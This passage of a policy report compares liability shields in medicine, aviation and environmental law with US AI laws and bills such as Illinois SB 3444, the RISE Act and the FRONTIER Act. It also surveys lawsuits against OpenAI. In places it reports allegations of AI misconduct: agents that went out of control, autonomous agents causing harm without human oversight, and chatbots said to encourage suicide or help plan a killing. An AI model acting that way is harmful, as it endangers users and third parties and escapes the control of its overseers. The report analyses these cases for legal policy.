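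The ruling also created a possible comparison group, the devices that the FDA clears through a shorter process. Most moderate-risk devices go through this process, in which the FDA mainly checks whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let patients bring state claims over a device cleared this way. The full review took the FDA about 1,200 hours and the shorter one about 20, according to figures the Court cited. If liability had been making devices safer, devices approved through the full review should have become less safe after 2008 relative to cleared ones.

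Such a comparison would have several weaknesses. Approved devices are riskier and often newer, so their injury rates could change for unrelated reasons. Most federal appeals courts that had considered the question had already blocked these claims before 2008, so the legal change was smaller than it looks. Manufacturers also file many of the injury reports that researchers would count, and a company that can no longer be sued might report injuries more freely. Recalls or repeat operations would be better measures, although recalls also depend partly on the company.

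The FDA example is still useful for designing a liability shield because it shows that advance approval requires a regulator with enough staff for a long review and the power to refuse. An AI developer changes its models far more often than a device maker changes a catheter, so approval of one version could soon be out of date.

### Older airplanes and the people who fly them

By the early 1990s, American makers of small airplanes faced lawsuits over crashes of planes they had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most of this liability once a plane was 18 years old. The makers didn't have to adopt any safety practice in return, although the act kept them liable if they had knowingly misled federal regulators about a defect.

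Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) used the age limit to compare planes whose makers had gained protection with newer planes whose makers had not. It estimated that the act reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 percent. Reducing a manufacturer's liability would normally weaken its reason to build safe products, but these manufacturers had sold the older planes long ago and no longer controlled them. The study therefore isolates how owners and pilots responded, as Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) explains.

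After the act, a pilot's family could no longer expect a payment from the manufacturer if an old plane crashed. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), Helland and Tabarrok attribute most of the fall in accidents to modest changes in the amount and type of flying. Owners also retired some older planes.

Accidents can fall because people fly less, even if each flight is no safer. Hypothetically, if flying in older planes fell by 10 percent and the risk of each flight fell by 4 percent, accidents would fall by 13.6 percent (0.90 × 0.96 = 0.864), mostly because of less flying. That still saves lives, but people lose flights they wanted to take. The estimate is also reliable only if nothing else affected older and newer planes differently in the same years.

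Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, describe another way liability can make people less safe. Liability expenses in the small-plane industry rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews estimate that this cut sales of new small planes by 90 percent and left pilots flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

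Their estimate is less convincing than Helland and Tabarrok's, because they had to separate the effect of liability from everything else that changed in the industry over two decades. Sales could also have fallen because of recessions or because used planes last so long. But the mechanism is plausible and is a fair argument for limiting liability where a new product is much safer than the one it replaces.

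Neither study is of much relevance to data breaches. A pilot can sell an old plane or refuse to fly at night, but Okafor could not inspect Millbrook's servers. If a shield had made her more careful, she could only have shared less information or frozen her credit. The aviation result is more relevant to businesses that build AI models into their own products. They can test a model and restrict what it does, so they might take more care if they could not recover their losses from the developer. This would not help people outside the transaction, such as the victims of a biological attack. Congress drew a similar distinction in the 1994 aviation act, which does not block suits by people hurt on the ground.

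### Companies that report their own pollution

Environmental law has the closest parallel to a liability shield that rewards companies for policing themselves. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a policy of reducing penalties for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Under the 2000 version of the policy, a company generally has 21 days to report a violation and 60 days to correct it. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and repeated violations at the same facility.

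The EPA can waive the part of a penalty that reflects how serious the violation was, but it usually still collects the money the company saved by breaking the rules. Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by delaying a new filter and would face a further $300,000 penalty for the seriousness of the violation. If it reported the violation, it could avoid the $300,000 but would still owe the $200,000, so it would gain nothing from the delay. Under Ohio's shield, by contrast, if Millbrook saved money by leaving its server exempt and still won, it would keep the savings.

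Many states have gone further than the EPA. Some grant immunity from penalties for violations that a company reports and corrects. Others have an audit privilege, which keeps the results of a company's environmental self-audit out of court. A privilege may encourage companies to look for problems, but it also hides evidence that they found one and ignored it. If Millbrook had a similar privilege for security, it could find the exempted server in its annual assessment and keep the report from Okafor. If the law instead offered immunity in return for disclosure, Millbrook would have to reveal the problem to qualify.

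In a 2008 study of the EPA's program, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they had immunity for what they reported. This is direct evidence that conditional protection can change what companies do. It also suggests that protection works best when companies expect an inspector to find the problem anyway.

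In a 2004 paper, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies reported with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The reported violations tended to be minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Companies may have fixed serious violations quietly or failed to find them. They may also have chosen not to report them for fear of lawsuits, which the EPA's policy does not prevent.

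Companies that report a violation under the program also promise to prevent a repeat. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel tested when companies kept such promises, using industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

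The last result is discouraging for a shield meant to improve the worst firms, because those firms were the least likely to keep their promises, though they have the most room to improve. As with employers' harassment programs, adopting a policy did not guarantee that anyone would act on it. Ohio also lacks the condition that most clearly helped, because no inspector visits firms that adopt a security framework.

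In a 2011 study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators meanwhile shifted inspections away from these facilities, which makes the compliance result harder to interpret, since fewer inspections will uncover fewer violations even if nothing improves. The improvement in environmental performance is more persuasive. But companies chose whether to take part, so some of the difference may come from managers who were already planning to clean up.

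The table compares the studies by what each setting required and who checked it.

| Setting | Condition for protection | Who checked | Measured effect | Relevance to a shield for security or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine doctors, 1990s | Followed a listed guideline | A court or screening panel, after an injury | Care improved on fetal distress; no added fall in cesareans; almost no use of the defense | High: nearly the same legal form as Ohio's shield |
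| Oregon claims, 2002–2009 | Followed a guideline, under a hypothetical law | Researchers reviewing old claims | 3 of 907 results change in the doctor's favor; 41 injuries might be preventable | High for lawsuits; no evidence on whether a shield changes behavior |
| National standard of care | None: the standard applied to every doctor | Courts, after an injury | Local practice moved toward the national rate | Medium: professionals respond to what a standard requires |
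| Military hospitals, 2003–2013 | None | No court | 5% less hospital care; no measurable harm | Low: doctors may have been taking too much care |
| Small aircraft after 1994 | Plane at least 18 years old | Nobody needed to judge the maker's conduct | 13.6% lower probability of an accident | Low for data breaches; higher where business customers control the risk |
| EPA self-reporting | Found, reported and fixed a violation | The EPA, backed by inspections | More reporting with immunity; better follow-through under close surveillance | High: rewards conduct that a regulator can verify |

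## AI laws and bills that offer a conditional shield

Device makers get protection from lawsuits only after the FDA has reviewed their product. Most AI laws and bills with a conditional shield instead follow Ohio's approach and leave any check until after something has gone wrong.

Texas, Colorado and Utah have enacted defenses for some AI companies, but none protects a frontier developer from a private suit over a severe harm. Stronger protections appear only in bills. The most generous, in Illinois, would have shielded developers from liability for negligence in the worst disasters if they had published certain documents. By the autumn of 2026, Congress was paying more attention to bills that would make developers easier to sue.

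### Defenses that states have enacted

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states offer safe harbors to companies that manage risk according to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The clearest example is Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Among other things, it prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in order to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce it.

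A company has a defense under the Texas act if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework. It can also qualify without following a framework, for example by finding the violation through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

The act applies to frontier developers whose models are available in Texas, but they have little use for this defense. Its main prohibitions require intent, which the developer of a general-purpose model would rarely have. A separate clause protects a company when somebody else misuses its system, without requiring any safety practices. The act also gives a developer no defense if an injured person sues for negligence, and neither does the federal credit for health-care security practices.

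Colorado's 2024 act concerned discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. It gave companies an affirmative defense if they found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or something equivalent. The defense applied only to enforcement by the attorney general, and the act did not address weapons or loss of control over a model. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then took up a rewrite, which may change or remove the defense.

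Utah has several narrow provisions. Companies can avoid penalties under its disclosure rules if their chatbots clearly tell people that they are talking to AI, and companies that join a state testing program can negotiate lighter enforcement. A 2025 law on mental-health chatbots comes closer to rewarding a safety framework, because it offers an affirmative defense to a supplier that writes a safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. The filings give Utah a list of the companies that want the protection, which Ohio lacks. But the law covers chatbots that offer something like therapy, so it would seldom apply to a general-purpose model.

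### Illinois SB 3444 and the largest disasters

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published two safety documents. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million. That would probably include models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing-industry news site that drew on reporting by Wired and Politico.

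A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. It must also involve one of two things:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- conduct by the model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

Because of the size threshold, a developer could owe less when the harm is greater. Suppose a careless developer has published the documents the shield requires, its model helps someone release a toxin, and each victim has a claim worth $1 million. The developer could owe $99 million if there were 99 victims, but would owe nothing if there were 100.

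A reasonable argument for treating disasters differently is that no developer could pay for the largest ones anyway. The Price-Anderson Act limits liability for nuclear accidents on similar grounds. But that act also led to industry-funded insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to PPC Land. The Illinois bill does not require insurance, so the toxin's 100 victims would get nothing from the developer or from a fund.

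The rule on human intervention gives a developer more protection when nobody is controlling its model, which is one of the situations that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent. If a criminal directs a model to break into a bank's computers and does $2 billion of damage, the harm does not count as critical because a person was in charge, so the bank can still sue the developer for negligence. If an AI agent did the same damage on its own, the shield would apply.

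#### What a developer would have to publish

The first document, a "safety and security protocol", is a safety framework under another name. The bill requires a high-level summary that covers, among other topics, how the developer tests for critical harms, which thresholds indicate a critical risk, how the developer reduces that risk and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The second document, a transparency report, summarizes a particular model's test results and the steps the developer took in response.

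The bill lists topics but sets no standards for them, so a developer could choose a very high threshold for danger. The developer must state "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, but it could comply by stating that it won't use any. It could also redact trade secrets and proprietary information without explaining each redaction. By contrast, Ohio requires a firm to conform, even if loosely, to a framework that someone else wrote.

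A developer must also have followed its protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model. If a company promised to monitor how people used its model but disbanded the monitoring team a month after release, the bill's wording would still protect it unless a court considered its neglect reckless. The cybersecurity laws are stricter. Ohio, for example, requires a firm to maintain and comply with its program.

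A developer would not need either document if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This would spare developers from repeating the paperwork for every minor update. But a new model can have abilities its developer did not expect, and a court would have to decide afterward what the developer should have foreseen.

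#### Fault and shortcuts

Most state cybersecurity laws that make an exception for bad conduct withdraw protection for gross negligence. The Illinois bill would withdraw it only for recklessness, which generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that missed an obvious danger through extreme carelessness might therefore keep its immunity. The bill does not call the protection an affirmative defense or say which side must prove recklessness. PPC Land assumes that victims would have to prove it. If so, the shield would be considerably stronger than Ohio's.

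A developer with a similar protocol could use either of two shortcuts. It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models. Or it could sign an agreement that gives a US federal agency access to its models for research and testing, and lets the agency release information about publicly available models. The developer would then certify to the Illinois attorney general that it had signed the agreement. Under another clause, complying with a substantially similar framework in another state would also count.

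The federal route is the only part of the bill that involves an outside tester before any harm occurs. The model does not have to pass the tests, so a developer would still qualify if an agency found serious weaknesses, although ignoring the findings might count as recklessness. The European route requires only that the developer agree to be bound by the European rules, so the shield might still apply even if a victim showed that the developer had broken them. The bill prohibits false certification but sets no penalty for it.

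The shortcuts also have a drafting problem. A developer that takes one "shall be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", but that subsection contains the fault condition as well as the two publishing requirements. A reckless developer could therefore argue that signing a testing agreement satisfied all three, and the official synopsis can be read the same way. A court would probably reject the argument, since it would be strange for Illinois to excuse recklessness in return for such an agreement, but a legislature should settle the point in the text.

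#### Support, opposition and the bill's fate

OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified for it and warned against a "patchwork" of state rules that could create friction without improving safety much. PPC Land also quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, as saying that 90 percent of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Few voters would endorse an exemption described that way, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would view a shield with demanding conditions.

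Cunningham himself told Politico in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, and that Illinois would keep holding corporations responsible for negligence. The bill was then in committee, with a deadline of April 24.

By June, the legislature had passed a different frontier AI bill, SB 315. It requires published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares state and federal proposals. Like the laws of California and New York, SB 315 makes safety frameworks compulsory instead of offering immunity to developers that write them. The comparison does not include SB 3444 among the state frontier laws.

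### Immunity when a professional uses the product

The best-developed federal shield covers harms that are much more ordinary. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*) in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product made while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. The client could still sue the professional for malpractice.

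Before releasing the product, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification sets out how the developer has instructed the model to behave. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and ways of failing.

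These conditions are tighter than those in Illinois. A developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. Its model card would have to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". That standard would rise if the leading companies improved their disclosures and fall if they all disclosed less.

The RISE Act also explicitly requires developers to update their documents within 30 days of discovering a flaw in a model. Suppose a pharmacist uses a model to check whether a patient's medicines are safe together, and on March 1 the developer discovers that the model misses a dangerous combination. The developer has until March 31 to update its documents. If a patient is harmed on March 20, the developer keeps its immunity, provided it has not been reckless.

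If the harm happens on April 10 and the developer still hasn't updated anything, the immunity lapses only if the missing update caused the harm. The patient would have to show that the pharmacist would have read the new warning and acted on it. That could be difficult, because busy professionals may not reread a technical document every month. But a developer that knew about a dangerous error and stayed silent for weeks could be found reckless.

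The bill doesn't provide for an outside check of the documents, so, as in Ohio, a court would first examine them after someone had been hurt. But because the documents are published, researchers and customers could test beforehand whether the model performs as the model card describes. Outsiders can't check Millbrook's security program this way because they can't read it.

The RISE Act would benefit frontier developers, because professionals use their models every day. It would override state claims against developers that qualify, except claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or harm outside professional use. It would not protect a developer sued over a biological attack, because the attacker would not be a professional serving a client. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not become law by December 1, 2025, when it was intended to take effect.

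### Private bodies that check developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on harms from AI agents, describes immunity as a "carrot" that lawmakers could offer in exchange for measures such as third-party audits. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 by Senator Jerry McNerney, came closest to that exchange. The first draft would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The plan resembled one by the policy analyst Dean Ball. The bill stalled in the state senate that year.

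Under SB 813, certifiers would have checked developers before any harm occurred rather than after. The bill's value would have depended on how strict the certifiers were, and a developer free to choose among several might have picked the most lenient, as careless websites may have done when choosing privacy seals.

These bodies, now usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs), are private groups that the government licenses to check an AI developer's safety practices. Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have created a licensing system for them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version enacted in 2026 only directs a legislative commission to study the idea. Two proposals in Congress would require the largest developers to undergo verification but give them no immunity.

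#### The FRONTIER Act protects the checkers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Its strictest requirements would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its safety framework and practices were adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not suppress or soften it first.

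The bill addresses several weaknesses that Edelman found in privacy seals. The department would write rules on conflicts of interest and could order a second assessment to check the result of the first. Congress's audit agency would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the AI industry. But the developer would still choose its own IVO, which would presumably want to be hired again.

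A favorable assessment would not give a developer immunity. It might even help plaintiffs, because the developer would have to publish a redacted copy that included any weaknesses the IVO had found. Environmental audit privileges, by contrast, make it harder for plaintiffs to use a company's audit findings.

The FRONTIER Act's liability shield protects the IVOs. An IVO would be immune from suit over a catastrophe resulting from a model it had assessed, as long as it held a license at the time of the assessment. The only exception is willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments, and that definition is harder to meet than recklessness. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than in an ordinary civil case,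 and could not demand documents until the judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss.

Suppose an IVO carelessly overlooked test results showing that a model could plan attacks on power stations. People hurt in such an attack could not sue the IVO for negligence. Companies that lost only money or property could not sue it even if it had deliberately ignored the results.

This is nearly the reverse of Edelman's proposal to make careless certifiers liable. The likely reason is that a single catastrophe could bankrupt any auditing firm many times over, so few might take the work without protection. The bill instead relies on the threat of losing a license. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored.

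That rule gives IVOs a strong, perhaps excessive, incentive to find problems. An IVO could protect its license by listing every conceivable weakness, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests. A developer that received 300 recommendations might have trouble telling which ones mattered.

#### What federal law would leave to the states

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would not affect generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence and product liability suits should survive, along with whatever incentive they create.

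The FRONTIER Act probably would not stop states from offering developers a voluntary shield either, because an offer imposes no obligation. But Illinois's SB 3444 has a clause that would end its shield if federal law established "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers, even if the federal law had no shield of its own. If Illinois had enacted SB 3444 and Congress then passed the FRONTIER Act, developers in Illinois would have lost their immunity while becoming subject to compulsory duties.

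Much of the FRONTIER Act comes from the broader Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that bill as a discussion draft on June 4 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, but it would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Developers would face IVOs without getting protection from lawsuits in return.

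The table compares the main provisions. The FRONTIER Act's column concerns its protection for IVOs, since it has none for developers.

| | Texas act (in force) | Illinois SB 3444 | RISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Found its own violation through testing, feedback or a review under a recognized framework | Published a protocol and transparency report; followed the protocol before release | Published a model card and specification; warned professionals about limitations | Held a federal license when it assessed the model |
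| Checker before harm | None | None, unless the developer chooses federal testing | None | Commerce Department, which licenses the IVO |
| Harms covered | Violations of the act; not private suits | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from listed causes | Errors while a professional serves a client | Losses from a catastrophic risk of the assessed model |
| Fault that ends protection | No stated level | Recklessness or intent | Recklessness or willful misconduct | Willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |
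| Duty to update | Must use the latest NIST guidance if relying on it | New documents for a materially different model; nothing further after release | Within 30 days of a new version or newly discovered material failure | New report within 7 days if an earlier finding no longer holds, though immunity does not depend on it |

The strength of the protection is badly matched to the strictness of the conditions. The Illinois bill offers frontier developers the most protection, since it covers the harms that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, but a developer could meet its conditions with documents that nobody outside the company had checked. The FRONTIER Act has by far the most thorough checks but offers developers no protection for passing them. Only SB 813 would have combined protection for the developer with a prior outside check.

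### The turn toward more liability

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the pause would have made an exception for laws viewed as "facilitating" AI. A state could have argued that a liability shield qualified, so the pause might have let states shield developers from liability while blocking new duties on them.

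A year later, even two opponents of AI regulation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks, wanted to hold developers financially responsible for the safety of their products. They argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). This position is hard to reconcile with a shield, because if the government relies on lawsuits instead of regulation, a developer with immunity would face neither.

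On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach involving its models, a new federal task force also warned developers to report such incidents immediately and repair the harm. It did not specify what would happen to those that failed to. Companies similarly weigh the consequences when deciding whether to seek a voluntary shield, and protection from an unspecified consequence is not worth much to them.

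Several members of Congress wanted to go further than existing law:

- **AI LEAD Act.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed to classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over them, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.
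- **Trump America AI Act.** This discussion draft would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes it.
- **A Senate negotiators' draft.** It combined a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
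- **A bill on hacking by AI agents.** Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make the agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Hawley argued for new AI rules at a hearing the day before Graham's report. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his stance as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Support for liability therefore crosses party lines, but supporters' reasons differ. Bessent and Sacks see lawsuits as a substitute for regulation, while Hawley wants both lawsuits and regulation.

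Trahan also wants both. On October 7, 2026, four months after she helped release the Great American AI Act, she published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that AI agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties matter here because they have no contract with the developer, never accepted its terms of use, and are the most likely victims of a weapon or a runaway agent. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

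The most direct contrast with Illinois's SB 3444 is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its AI model, unless someone else substantially and unforeseeably altered it. It would supplement state tort law with a list of factors for deciding whether a model is defective, so court cases would focus more on the product than on the developer's paperwork. A developer could not defend itself by claiming that the model "acted on its own", a claim that could have helped it qualify for immunity under SB 3444.

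The model bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. If Millbrook built a pharmacy assistant on a frontier model, the developer could not use its standard terms to make Millbrook pay for the model's defects. A patient could sue both companies, and each would pay a share based on how much it contributed to the harm. Several states have also considered increasing developers' liability. PPC Land mentions bills in New York and Rhode Island, backed by the law professor Gabriel Weil.

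These proposals assume that current law is too weak or too uncertain, and some evidence supports this. Eastland found legal experts who doubted that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws were strong enough for the government to rely on. Both the developer and the customer influence what an AI agent does, and few precedents establish who pays when it causes harm or how careful the developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Until courts or legislators settle this, a frontier developer cannot know how much liability a shield would remove.

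## Whether a shield would change what frontier developers do

The lawsuits against OpenAI give some idea of what a shield would be worth. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints from two days in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general filed one each, a mother filed a proposed class action over the collection of children's data, and the other four were filed for people who say that ChatGPT harmed them or a relative. The more of these suits a shield would stop, the more it would be worth to a developer, and the leading proposal would stop few of them.

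### The suits that developers face now

The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other customers that its products were safe when they were not. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's unkept pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and its admissions about agents that went out of control. Iowa separately challenges how the company tested autonomous agents. Texas has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

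The best-developed proposal for shielding frontier developers would not block any of these state suits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would protect certified developers only from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. Claims under consumer protection and privacy statutes would continue.

Many of the private suits concern users who harmed themselves. In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate a group of them, in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The motion behind that order, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discusses eight of the cases, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. A developer might call suicide a misuse of its product, but the families would answer that the product encouraged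 it, so Ball's shield might not end these cases early.

Other suits concern a user's attack on someone else, the situation Ball has in mind. Fortune (2025) described the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. Three more suits concern a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In another, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman a personalized plan for killing her husband. These cases are a minority of the known suits, but a suit over a biological attack would look much more like them than like a consumer protection case.

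### What courts do with negligence, products and standards

In the Florida cases, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if a judge finds a duty, plaintiffs have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused the deaths. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that negligence claims like these will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

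Product liability could be easier for plaintiffs because the maker of a defective product can be strictly liable, meaning liable however careful it was. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Courts have usually treated software as a service, which helps OpenAI. But Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a court that treated a chatbot as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. A widow suing over the Florida shooting makes a related argument, that freedom of speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

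Courts may take years to settle the question, and they may reach different answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge let key claims go forward in May 2025, but the parties reportedly settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI in favor of a similar case in state court, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

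Following a recognized standard helps a developer somewhat in court but doesn't guarantee a win. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported decisions about technologies from railroads to medical devices. Complying with a standard was almost never enough for the defendant to win, and violating one was rarely enough for the plaintiff to win. Judges mostly treated standards as evidence, and often argued about whether an expert had applied the standard properly to the facts. The survey is fairly small and leaves out unreported cases, so it cannot show how much following a standard lowers settlements.

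Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to carry even less weight than most, because these standards have appeared before engineers have settled on good practice or learned much from accidents. A statute that ended claims would therefore give developers protection they are unlikely to get from judges. But plaintiffs can overcome even a statutory presumption, as they did in a Texas case against Toyota, partly by arguing that the standard the company had met was inadequate.

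### When the harm is more than a developer can pay

Liability, and therefore a shield from it, affects a developer's budget least for the worst harms. Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion in damages, including insurance payouts, and users might misuse its models in three ways. All the figures are invented.

| Harm from one incident | Chance each year | Expected harm each year | Expected payment each year |
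|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 2% | $4 million | $4 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | $100 million | $5 million |

Even if the victims won every case, the developer would expect to pay $19 million a year for misuse that costs other people $114 million. The whole gap comes from the trillion-dollar catastrophe. A full shield would save the developer $19 million a year, so the developer would not spend more than that to qualify, even on a precaution that prevented most of the $100 million in expected harm.

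The nuclear industry has the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap, set at the most insurance the industry can get, helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't make an accident any smaller. Nuclear operators also stay liable for harm that intruders cause if the operator's security was inadequate, whereas Ball would shield certified AI developers from liability in the equivalent case.

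People cannot easily use the courts to stop a catastrophe in advance either. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue over an existential risk before it caused harm.

### Safety frameworks that the law already requires

Ohio's shield rewards firms for adopting a framework that they could otherwise ignore. But since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company of that size.

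New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. One way to comply is to follow the Act's voluntary code of practice, which includes a written framework. Developers that violate the Act can be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company that takes in $40 billion a year.

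A shield that required only a published framework would therefore reward these developers for doing what the law already requires. To change their conduct, it would have to require a better framework than the law does, or an outside check on whether they follow it.

Companies' safety frameworks could be much better. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in December 2025, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice in the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or said what capabilities would make them pause development. The criteria reflect the researchers' view of good practice, and a high score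 would not prove that a company's models were safe. But the missing risk limits and pause conditions are what a court would most need to decide whether a developer had broken its own rules.

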